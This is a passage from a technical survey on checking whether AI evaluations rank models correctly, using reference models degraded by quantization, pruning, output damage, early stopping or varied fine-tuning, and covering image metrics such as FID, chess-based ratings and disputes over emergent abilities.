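Even when the amount of planted training data is known exactly, it may not be the right label for the finished model. Wei and colleagues trained six more billion-parameter models and planted the items in only part of each training run. Two models got the items in the first or second half of training, and four got them in one of the quarters. All six runs were the same length.

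The model trained on the items in the first quarter of training no longer retained them by the end. The model trained on them in the last quarter retained more than the ordinary model, which was trained on them throughout. The researchers also tracked recognition of the most heavily repeated items across checkpoints in the four models that each received the items in a different quarter. Recognition rose while the items were being added, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

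A tester who counted copies in the training text would give these models the same level and wrongly blame the evaluation for scoring them differently. The same mistake is possible with checkpoints from a single run, where a later checkpoint was trained on everything an earlier one was, and more. If the relevant text came early, the later checkpoint can retain less of it, in which case a sound test should give it a lower score.

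## Experiments with deliberately degraded models and outputs

A tester can damage a model after training by quantizing it (storing its parameters less precisely), removing some of its parameters or adding noise. This checks the tasks and the scoring together. To check only the scoring, the tester can damage an intact model's outputs before scoring them, for example by deleting sentences from an essay.

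### Compressed models that keep their scores

Developers often compress models, so there is plenty of evidence on quantization. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed copies of Llama 2 and Yi models with the originals, using six quantization methods and seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which they call *flips*.

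They also made two graded series from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one by removing more and more of its last layers and the other by deleting a growing share of its parameters (*pruning*). On MMLU, flips rose steadily in both series but accuracy barely changed, so a calibration curve of accuracy would show a plateau.

The flips cancel surprisingly well, given that a right answer on a four-option question can turn into any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap averages 0.76 when the model is right and 0.43 when it is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

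Suppose a model with those rates gets 60% of the questions right. It loses 3.0 points when right answers change. Wrong answers change on 5.3% of all questions, and if a third of those become right, the model regains 1.8 points. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although nearly 5% of the questions switched between right and wrong. The true loss is usually even smaller, because more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right.

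Many flips occur on questions where the model was nearly undecided, so they don't necessarily mean that it has lost knowledge. But the models with many flips also did worse on MT-Bench, a test of free-form conversation graded by GPT-4. At least some of the damage was therefore real, and accuracy scores didn't show it. Flips still can't replace accuracy as a measure of capability, because they measure distance from the original, and a copy that had improved would show flips too.

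Counting the answers that flip when a model is degraded also requires a control. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision-making model, reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to find out how many answers change without any compression.

The number of bits is a poor guide to how much different compression methods degrade a model. On MMLU, an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant changed 36.4% of Yi 34B's right answers, while a 4-bit method called AWQ changed only 3.4%. SmoothQuant also rounds the intermediate values that the model computes, which may be why it did more harm here.

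Dutta and colleagues also consider adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. They argue that the generated text would get worse but *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss, would stay the same however strong the noise, because positive and negative errors cancel. Perplexity would stay the same only if the noisy probabilities were not rescaled to add up to 1. With rescaling, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ raises the average loss by up to σ²/2, so the noise would usually show up in perplexity.

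### How many questions it takes to call a curve flat

A tester who reports a plateau between two levels is claiming that the evaluation gives both models the same score. That claim requires more evidence than a failure to find a difference, and Singh (2026) calculated how much more in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions whose answers changed between right and wrong was 12%. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right.

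To show that two models' scores differ by less than a margin m, a tester needs about

number of questions = 6.18 × f / m²

where f is the share of questions that flip. This gives the test an 80% chance of success if the models truly have equal accuracy, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring them equivalent. At typical flip rates and a margin of 2 points, MMLU needs about 2,160 questions. GPQA, a much harder science test, needs only about 750, because compression flips fewer of its answers. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers, and any true difference between the models raises them further.

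Few published comparisons are this strong. Among comparisons of older compressed models, 5% could establish equality within 2 points and 27% showed a difference. For newer models, the figures were 17% and 6%. Most of the remaining comparisons had too few questions to support either conclusion, and a graded series with the same number of questions would have the same problem.

Copies of a model damaged by the same method can also score differently by chance. GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of rounding a model's parameters to 4 bits, each use a small sample of text to decide how to round them. Singh compared the methods on identical samples and repeated the comparison with five different draws. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. A tester who wants to rank two similar kinds of damage therefore needs several copies of each,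 made with different samples.

### Constant answers that look like ability

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, did more severe damage to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 752 million parameters. In each of its 186 linear layers, they replaced every weight with −s, 0 or s, where s is the average size of the weights in that layer. They trained the model on 72.4 million tokens during the conversion so that it could adapt.

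On the ten benchmarks where the ternary model could demonstrably tell right answers from wrong ones, it kept an average of 77.1% of the original model's score. The table shows six of these, followed by three on which it gave the same answer to every question. The last column is calculated after subtracting the score a guesser would get.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Original | Ternary | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
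|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading) | 25% | 38.3% | 34.0% | 89% | 68% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 69.0% | 60.7% | 88% | 56% |
| SciQ (science) | 25% | 66.0% | 54.7% | 83% | 72% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 47.3% | 37.3% | 79% | 55% |
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 50% | 88.0% | 59.3% | 67% | 24% |
| AG News (news topics) | 25% | 66.0% | 36.0% | 55% | 27% |
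| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 100% | – |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 50% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 100% | – |
| CoLA (grammar) | 50% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 100% | – |

The losses are uneven, and they look smaller than they are because the share of the score kept includes points from guessing. Excluding those points lowers the average share kept across the ten benchmarks from 77% to about 54%.

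The last three rows would suggest that the conversion did no harm at all. But if 65.7% of the sentences in a grammar test are acceptable, a model that always answers "acceptable" scores 65.7%. Malik and colleagues guard against this by accepting a benchmark only if the ternary model passes two tests:

accuracy > the larger of guessing and the most common label's share + 2 standard errors

balanced accuracy > guessing + 2 standard errors

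*Balanced accuracy* is the model's accuracy calculated separately for each label, then averaged. A model that always answers "acceptable" gets all of the acceptable sentences right and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The original model has exactly the same scores on these three benchmarks, so it probably gave one constant answer too. In that case, its scores were already at the floor and could not have shown the effect of any damage. The two models also tie on four more two-label benchmarks, at exactly 100% minus the most common label's share, which is the score a model gets by always choosing the rarer label.

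The guards suit the paper's purpose of finding out what the ternary model can still do, but for calibration, a tester should apply them to the original model instead. The paper leaves ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, out of the average because the ternary model scores 27.1%, close to guessing. The original model scored 38.5%, so the benchmark correctly registered the damage, and leaving it out makes the ternary model look better.

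On MMLU, the ternary model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions and scored 23.0%, against 44.7% for the original. Malik and colleagues switched to the cloze format to test whether the low score was only due to a bias towards one letter. The two models then scored 27.3% and 27.0%. The new format removed the letter bias, but it apparently also reduced the original's score to about chance, so the difference between the models disappeared.

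A separate check suggests that the difference was real. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from each model's internal activity. Its accuracy was 43.8% with the original and about 26% with the ternary model, so most of the knowledge it could find in the original was gone. But the experiment used only one strength of damage and one amount of retraining, so it does not show how much of the loss was due to the rounding itself and how much longer training would have repaired.

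### Removing content from the outputs

Damaging a text directly gives the tester more control over the order. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) justify that order in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* with an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce text B from text A without consulting the subject again, B cannot contain more information about the subject than A.

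The paper that introduced the GEM metric took human reviews of 300 research papers and damaged them in three ways. The first deleted every other sentence, the second also had GPT-4o fill the gaps, and the third replaced the whole review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the paper's abstract. The table gives the change in average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. GEM uses a language model to estimate how much one review helps to predict another review of the same paper. GEM-S does the same but ignores whatever the abstract would already reveal. BERTScore compares the words of two reviews by similarity of meaning.

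| Scoring method | Sentences deleted | Deleted and filled in | Written from abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as examiner | −1.29 | −0.42 | +0.72 |
| GEM | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| GEM-S | −0.41 | −0.21 | −0.57 |
| BERTScore | −0.10 | −0.19 | +0.84 |

The GPT-4o examiner reacted most strongly to missing sentences, so a tester who had only deleted sentences would have judged it the best of the four. But it preferred reviews that Claude wrote from the abstract alone to the human reviews. Blackwell's argument does not cover Claude's reviews, because Claude wrote them from scratch instead of deriving them from the human ones. They are very likely less informative, but this is a judgement about reviewers, and some of the human reviews may have been poor.

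The examiner's scores also rose when the researchers rephrased the reviews or added meaningless sentences. A test with damaged texts therefore needs a control in which the text changes but its quality doesn't. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, include one. AutoMetrics is a system that builds scoring methods from a small number of human ratings, and its developers measure

sensitivity = share of outputs whose damaged version scores lower

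stability = 1 − average change in score after a harmless rewording

A language model invented the kinds of damage for each task. Sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8% on three tasks, where random scores would give 50%. On the same tasks, with Qwen3 32B as the judge, Kendall's tau between the system's scores and human ratings of undamaged outputs was only 0.32 to 0.37. Noise in the human ratings limits how high tau can go, but it is also easier to recognise a damaged answer than to rank two undamaged ones.

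### Increasing severity

Testing outputs damaged at a single severity can show only whether the score falls. In *Litmus*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) corrupted ten outputs in each of three domains at five severities, adding new damage at each step. Litmus is a system from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that designs scoring methods by analysing an AI application's source code. The team compared it with other systems and correlated each system's scores for undamaged outputs with separate quality labels.

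On scientific questions, two automatically written marking guides earned 0.95 out of 1 for lowering the scores of corrupted answers. But when a Claude model used them to mark 58 undamaged answers, the marks had correlations of only −0.06 and −0.12 with whether the answers were right. Litmus earned 0.94 on corrupted answers and had a correlation of 0.72. The judge may have given nearly all the real answers full marks, in which case corrupted answers would still score lower, but the marks could not separate right answers from wrong ones. When two OpenAI models applied the same guides, the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.75, so the guides alone did not cause the poor results.

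These results show why tests with artificial damage are more useful for rejecting an evaluation than for approving one. If the score stays flat when half the content is missing, the evaluation is insensitive to content. But if the score falls, the evaluation may still miss the weaknesses of less capable models. A weak model may write a complete, fluent answer that rests on a misunderstanding, and deleting every other sentence from a strong model's answer doesn't reproduce that error.

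Image generation offers a direct comparison between the two kinds of weakness. The usual measures convert images into lists of numbers, called features, and calculate the distance between the features of two sets of images. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, define the response to damage of severity s as

Δ(s) = distance between the features of the damaged images and those of the originals

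and require that

Δ(s₁) < Δ(s₂) whenever s₁ < s₂

This condition is stricter than monotonicity as defined earlier, because a measure that plateaus fails it. The researchers applied blur, noise, compression and other damage at five severities to six collections of images, and report that their own measures, APEX-CLIP and APEX-DINO, consistently rose with severity. They also set a detection limit, much as a chemist would with a blank. They measured the distance between random subsets of undamaged images 20 times, and counted damage as detected if the distance for the damaged images exceeded the 95th percentile of those readings.

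The table compares seven measures, including FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), for years the standard measure of image quality. The last two columns give Spearman's correlation with people's ratings, first for artificially damaged images and then for images from ten real generators.

| Measure | Source of features | Damage detected | Correlation, damaged images | Correlation, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
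| FID | Inception-v3 | 87.2% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| FWD | wavelets | 56.7% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| APEX-CLIP | CLIP | 96.7% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| APEX-DINO | DINOv2 | 93.3% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| KID | Inception-v3 | 89.4% | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 96.7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| DINO+MMD | DINOv2 | 93.3% | 0.65 | 0.71 |

FID scores match human judgments best on damaged images, but on generated images the match is so weak that chance could explain it. DINO+MMD comes last on damaged images and ties for first on generated ones. A tester who chose a measure by its results on damaged images would have kept FID and discarded DINO+MMD, one of the two best measures for comparing generators. Most of the differences in the damaged-image column are small, so its exact order means little. The last two columns differ much more for the older features than for those from CLIP and DINOv2, networks trained on far more varied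 images.

### An image measure that moves the wrong way

FID can also get worse while images improve. A lower FID is supposed to be better because it means that generated images more closely resemble a reference set of real ones. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing random noise in steps. They made a graded series of eight levels, from 15 to 50 steps. More steps generally improved the images, according to ImageReward, an automatic substitute for human judgement.

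As the number of steps rose, the generator's FID improved when measured against two collections of faces but got worse against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain photographs of many subjects. Whether the same generator's calibration curve sloped up or down therefore depended on which real images the tester chose. Lee and Pak also cite *Rethinking FID*, a 2024 study by Jayasumana and colleagues, which found that stronger distortion sometimes improved FID.

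The researchers attribute this to FID mixing two qualities, how realistic each image is and how much of the reference collection's variety the generator covers. FID followed realism more closely for faces, but it followed variety for the three varied collections, and variety can shrink while individual images improve. If more steps did reduce variety, the worse FID scores were partly correct, and the mistake was to treat the number of steps as a level of overall quality. The link between the reference collection and the slope rests on only six collections, but it also appeared when the researchers replaced FID's features or its distance formula.

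Whether a measure tracks quality correctly also depends on how much the outputs differ. Gallegati and colleagues scored unfinished images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and every measure, including FID, improved clearly over the first 95 of 100 steps, during which most of the noise disappears. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) examines the last iterations of a 1,000-step process, when little noise remains. The paper's own measure improved steadily over these iterations, but FID did not. The building-model benchmarks had the same problem with closely spaced checkpoints.

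The same conflict appeared in a comparison of released image generators, without artificial damage. *SDXL* (2023), which introduced the generator of that name, reports that people clearly preferred the new generator's images to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but FID, with COCO as the reference, ranked it below both.

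## Whether the reference models have the levels assigned to them

When FID got worse as an image generator took more steps, either FID or the assumption that more steps produce better images could have been wrong. Anyone who uses a graded series makes a similar assumption, that the later checkpoint, the larger model or the less damaged copy is more capable. Some findings give reason to doubt this. Models forgot items that researchers had planted early in their training, compression harmed some abilities far more than others, and one model in Pythia, an open series for studying training, lost a skill it had learned. Several groups have checked the assumption more directly.

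### Checkpoints and finished models

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints taken at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token training run with separate models whose training ended at those points. They then fine-tuned all four models on the same number of mathematics questions with answers. The table shows the average score on six ordinary benchmarks, and the share of problems from the two easiest levels of MATH that each fine-tuned model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

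| Model | Six benchmarks | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished run, 20 billion tokens | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| Finished run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

On the six benchmarks, the checkpoints are barely behind the finished models. Doubling the training text adds about 3 points, so a deficit of 0.32 points makes the checkpoint at 40 billion roughly equal to a finished run of 37 billion. On the mathematics problems, this checkpoint solves about half as many as the finished 40-billion model and is well behind even the finished 20-billion one. Of the 437 Level 1 problems, the checkpoint solved 41 and the finished 40-billion model about 78. That gap is nearly four standard errors, although the standard error doesn't cover variation between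 training or fine-tuning runs.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the checkpoints' missing *learning-rate decay*, which is also why Magnusson and colleagues left checkpoints out when they fitted loss to compute. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments made to a model's parameters during training, and decay gradually shrinks them. Large adjustments let the model learn quickly but keep overshooting the best values, while the small final ones let the parameters settle. Under one common schedule, which follows half a cosine wave from the peak rate down to zero, a checkpoint a quarter of the way through a run is still training at 85% of the peak rate. A model whose whole run lasts 40 billion tokens, by contrast, has settled by the end of it.

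The paper also mentions that the checkpoints missed some repetition of the data, but no experiment separates this effect from that of decay. Decay can hardly explain everything, because the checkpoint at 40 billion solved fewer level 2 problems than the one at 20 billion (78 against 113), even though it was further along the schedule. Chance variation between fine-tuning runs might account for that.

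A tester who puts checkpoints and finished models in one series could blame a mathematics test for an error in the levels assigned to the models. Training each model in its own complete run avoids this. Separate runs of 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens total 300 billion, less than twice the 160 billion needed for a single run that supplies all four checkpoints.

Even when training runs are finished, the models' capabilities can still differ from the assumed order. Qi and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens each, then gave both the same mathematics training. The smaller model solved 12.1% of mathematics problems at the first attempt and the larger one 11.3%. With 160 billion tokens, the scores were 12.8% and 22.0%, so the larger size evidently helped only after enough pretraining. More pretraining also stopped helping the smaller model.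 Between 160 billion and 320 billion tokens, its success rate within 16 attempts on reasoning tasks outside mathematics fell from 55.3% to 54.4%, and from 64.9% to 62.6% in versions that also had reinforcement learning. These drops are small, but they go against the assumed order.

### Why unfinished models can still rank training data

The gap between checkpoints and finished models seems to contradict DataDecide, where Magnusson and colleagues found that checkpoints rank training recipes about as well as finished models that used the same compute. Both results can hold, because a ranking of recipes doesn't need the right absolute level:

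score of checkpoint = score of finished model − penalty for stopping early

Suppose that finished models trained with recipes A and B would score 52% and 50%, and that stopping training early lowers each score by 3 points. The checkpoints score 49% and 47%, which keeps A ahead because both lose the same amount. But if the tester compares A's checkpoint with B's finished model, A appears worse, at 49% against 50%.

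The penalty cancels out only if it is similar for every recipe. DataDecide supports this only for models without fine-tuning, on benchmarks much like the six on which the *EvoLM* checkpoints lost about 0.3 points. After fine-tuning, the checkpoints lost between 2 and 9 points on MATH. If the penalty also varies that much between recipes, a developer who plans to fine-tune could choose the wrong recipe by comparing checkpoints.

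### The order depends on how testers draw out the ability

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by the developers SII and Xinxu AI, describes a single training run of 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers scored checkpoints on 22 benchmarks. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly on mathematics, science, code and instruction following, then scored the result on a different set of 13 benchmarks. Between about 5.3 trillion and 7 trillion tokens, the average score before fine-tuning fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Learning-rate decay cannot explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, because the learning rate was the same at both points.

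The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so a change of 0.6 points could be due to chance. Their scores for all 23 checkpoints are better evidence. The table shows Kendall's tau between training step and score across these checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13, from 2.1 to 7 trillion tokens | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 10, from 7.5 to 11.5 trillion tokens | 0.31 | 0.91 |

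The fine-tuned scores follow the training order much more closely, especially late in the run, where the ordinary scores are nearly flat. The most likely explanation is that the model kept improving in ways that the ordinary evaluation did not detect. But the 13 benchmarks may be more sensitive than the 22 even without fine-tuning. Scoring both versions of each checkpoint on the same benchmarks would settle this. The two rows should also be considered separately, because the first group had two *epochs* (passes through the data) of fine-tuning and the second had one.

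Unequal fine-tuning is also a problem in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model with 7 billion parameters. The developers fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same data to track progress through *mid-training*, a later stage of pretraining with more reasoning and instruction data. The score on the MATH-500 problems rose from 35.8% to 74.1% over this stage. The last checkpoint was fine-tuned for three epochs and the earlier ones for two, so the change in scores at the last checkpoint combines the effects of more mid-training and more fine-tuning. The developers call the results diagnostic rather than a matched comparison, and scores on some benchmarks fell between checkpoints.

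Fine-tuning can also hide an ability. Near the end of general pretraining, the ZGCM-1 model averaged 59.5% on a sample of MMLU questions, but the fine-tuned version scored 44.2%. The two tests may have differed in their questions or prompts, so the gap does not exactly measure the harm from fine-tuning.

Scores after a brief fine-tuning run also depend on the fine-tuning data, not just the checkpoint. The developers fine-tuned one checkpoint on three versions of the same collection, each filtered more strictly than the last. Scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose from 58.5% to 65.1% and then to 68.6%. Scores on the programming test HumanEval+ fell from 73.8% to 65.0%, then rose to 67.6%.

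Even with fixed data, the amount can decide the order. *No Second Run* describes how scores grow during fine-tuning with the formula

score = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

where N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ the amount at the first measurement, b the score at that point and k the gain from ten times more data. Suppose one model has b = 46 and k = 4, and another has b = 40 and k = 10. The first is 6 points ahead at the start, they draw level at ten times the data, and the second is 6 points ahead at a hundred times. A tester has to say which of these amounts defines the level.

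The ranking of reference models can also depend on how many attempts they are allowed. Qi and colleagues trained one model with reinforcement learning for up to 32 epochs. Its success at the first attempt kept improving until about 8 to 16 epochs, but its success within 16 attempts fell sharply after 4. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but narrowed the range it could solve at all. The 8-epoch model therefore ranks above the 4-epoch model for a user who wants a single answer, but below it for a user who can check many.

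*No Second Run* partly avoids the choice by testing each checkpoint of the 801 model with several kinds of prompt and scoring, and keeping the best result on each benchmark. This suits a tester who wants to know what a model can do at all, but it also favours lucky results. If two methods are equally good and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the better of the two results is on average 0.56 points too high.

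### Giving every model the same preparation

Released models differ in how much their training resembled a given test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it. They did this for 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

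Without this preparation, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.52, so they disagreed about roughly one pair of models in four. With it, the average tau rose to 0.76, and they disagreed about roughly one pair in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Preparation also increased the share of variance in the scores explained by the single dimension that best accounts for differences between models, from 70% to 86%. Models' positions on that dimension rose with the compute used to pretrain them.

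This is encouraging for graded series, because it suggests that much of the conflict over which model is better comes from unequal practice. However, the result has a selection effect, because the researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any sensible test should rank most models correctly across such a wide range. Neighbouring checkpoints are much harder to rank.

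The method measures how good a model can become at a task with further training. An evaluation of finished products, which people will use as they are, should sometimes rank two models in the opposite order.

### Levels from direct measurement

In some fields, testers can measure a reference model's level instead of inferring it from training. One is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a *policy*, a program's rule for choosing actions, would perform without running it. The estimate uses recordings of other policies, which is useful in medicine or robotics, where trying out a bad policy could be dangerous. Performance is measured by the policy's *return*, the total reward it collects, with later rewards usually counting for less.

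Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built graded series of policies to test such methods. For simulated robots that run or hop, they saved 11 evenly spaced snapshots of a policy in training, from random to expert performance. But they didn't use the amount of training as the level. They ran every policy in the simulator at least 1,000 times and recorded its average return, adding runs until the uncertainty was small enough. They then compared each method's estimates with these values in three ways: by the size of the errors, by rank correlation, and by

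regret = true return of the best policy − best true return among the k policies with the highest estimates

Regret measures what a user would lose by trusting the method to pick a shortlist of k policies. Measuring the size of the method's errors is a fuller test than training steps allow, because it requires knowing how well each policy performs, and training steps give at most an order. On other tasks, Fu and colleagues took snapshots from four training algorithms and found that performance over training varied widely between algorithms and tasks, so labelling those policies by training time would have been a poor substitute for running them.

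Snapshots of one policy also tend to resemble each other. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) criticises the earlier benchmark for this and uses two training algorithms, each with three settings, and four levels of random noise in the actions. Its policies therefore differ in both training and deliberate damage, and the researchers still measure every policy's return. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) follows the earlier design, with ten policies of varying ability per task. In all these cases the level is trustworthy because it is the same quantity that the methods try to estimate, in the same simulator, but a policy's return at hopping does not measure its ability at other tasks.

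Chess provides independent levels for language models, since the results of games can fix a player's rating. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had models play against Dragon 1, a chess program with adjustable strength. Its weakest setting has an Elo rating of about 250 on the scale of the website chess.com, and each further setting adds about 125. The model's expected score in a game, counting a draw as half a point, is

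expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − model's rating) / 400))

The researchers chose the rating at which a model's total expected score equals its total actual score. OpenAI's o3, with low reasoning effort, was rated about 758. It played against six settings, and with 30 games at each, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70 points either way.

That interval accounts only for chance variation in the game results. The rating also depends on skills other than chess, because a model loses if it repeatedly fails to give a valid move. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training for reasoning lost 72% of their games through such errors. The conditions of play can also change a rating considerably. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives an earlier chess model by Karvonen a rating of 2000 when it plays only White and 1301 overall.

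The opponents' ratings are uncertain too. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives approximate ratings for Stockfish, another chess program, of 1,320 at level 0, 2,204 at level 5 and at least 3,200 at level 20. The levels are not evenly spaced, and the ratings change with the program's version, the computer and the time allowed. At low levels, Stockfish still looks far ahead but is programmed to choose inferior moves often, so a model might do better or worse against it than against a person with the same rating.

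The opponent also has to suit the model. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), five language models played Stockfish set to 1320, and all five were at the floor, with typical final positions about as hopeless as a random player's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was competitive against Stockfish set to 2200, but the researchers had offered it some of Stockfish's own candidate moves, so the result doesn't show that it could play at that strength unaided.

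Despite these problems, rated chess models could make a good graded series for another test of chess skill, such as a set of puzzles. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* lists language models rated at about 1,750, 2,000 and 2,630. Those gaps are large enough that considerable error in the ratings would not change the models' order, and the ratings come from games rather than puzzles.

### The circularity of checking benchmarks with benchmarks

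Most abilities have no equivalent of a chess rating, so testers often rely on an established benchmark to confirm that their reference models are in the right order. If they then use those models to test a new benchmark, they learn only whether the two benchmarks agree. In *EvoLM*, for example, the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens is level with the finished model on ordinary benchmarks but scores half as high on the mathematics test. Whichever of these a tester used to order the models, the other would look faulty.

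Agreement between two benchmarks can also mislead, because they may share a weakness. Suppose a model's score on each is the sum of its capability, its skill at multiple choice, and benchmark-specific noise. Suppose also that capability and multiple-choice skill are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that the noise has a variance of 0.5. The correlation between the two benchmarks is then 2/2.5, or 0.8, which looks like strong confirmation, but each benchmark's correlation with capability is only 1/√2.5, or about 0.63.

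One remedy is to use the model's loss on ordinary text as its level. Loss needs no answer key, changes smoothly as the model learns, and can correct for some effects of unfinished training. Magnusson and colleagues included checkpoints when they fitted accuracy to loss, so their method predicts the same accuracy on ordinary benchmarks for a checkpoint and a finished model with the same loss. It is less clear whether models with equal loss also perform equally after fine-tuning, and *EvoLM* gives no losses for the four models it compares.

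Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt provide the best evidence for loss. They measured it on Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific papers from 2025, which none of their models could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking by loss before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51, because such training tends to raise benchmark scores while making ordinary text less predictable to the model. Loss is therefore a reasonable label for pretraining checkpoints but a poor one for finished chatbots. It is also a weak check on an evaluation that scores the probability of answers, since familiarity with the same kind of text could improve both results.

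Using several benchmarks helps only as far as their errors differ. In the invented example, averaging ten multiple-choice benchmarks would raise the correlation with capability from 0.63 to 0.70, and no number of them could raise it above 0.71, because their scores all depend on the same skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Adding a test in which models write their own answers would help more. Qi and colleagues use another kind of measure, in which a separate model with 8 billion parameters rates the quality of solutions. Its ratings correlated with accuracy at roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most of their tasks, but only weakly on a test of common sense. Such a model has its own biases, though they may differ from those of an answer key.

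If the measures disagree about which of two models is more capable, the tester can leave their order undecided and count only the pairs on which all the measures agree. This makes the remaining order more reliable but the test easier, because those pairs will mostly be models that differ widely in capability. An evaluation that passes may still be unable to separate models of similar capability.

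Repeating training with new seeds reduces the effect of chance. Suppose one level is truly 2 points better than the next on average, and runs at each level vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as some of DataDecide's billion-parameter models did. With one run at each level, the two levels will come out in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging three runs at each level reduces this to 11%. If the tester fine-tunes the models, that step needs repeating too, which the developers in *No Second Run* did not do. But new seeds cannot correct a mistake that every run shares. If the missing decay held back the *EvoLM* checkpoints, they would trail the finished models with any seed, and repeating the experiment would make the wrong labels look more certain.

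## Experiments on sudden jumps in the curve

Random seeds matter most when a score jumps from one level to the next, because a single lucky training run can look like a sudden gain in capability. A jump may also come from the evaluation, if its scoring or format hides earlier progress, or from the model, if it acquired a skill all at once. To separate these causes, researchers can score the same answers differently, train many copies of each model with different seeds, or copy part of the internal activity of a model from after the jump into one from before it.

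The dispute over jumps began with comparisons of models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

### Scoring the same answers again

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the researchers' own metrics had produced some of these jumps. They start from a loss that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

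loss per token = (N / c)^α, with α negative

chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)

chance that L tokens are all right = e^(−L × loss)

Although the chance of getting each token right grows smoothly, a score that requires the whole answer to be right stays near zero and then climbs steeply, as in the earlier example of ten steps in a row.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3% of five-digit answers right. On a test of 20 questions it would score zero more than half the time, and a tester might conclude that it can't do arithmetic at all.

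Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The series had only four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest model was 26 times the size of the next, so a steep rise between those two is not surprising.

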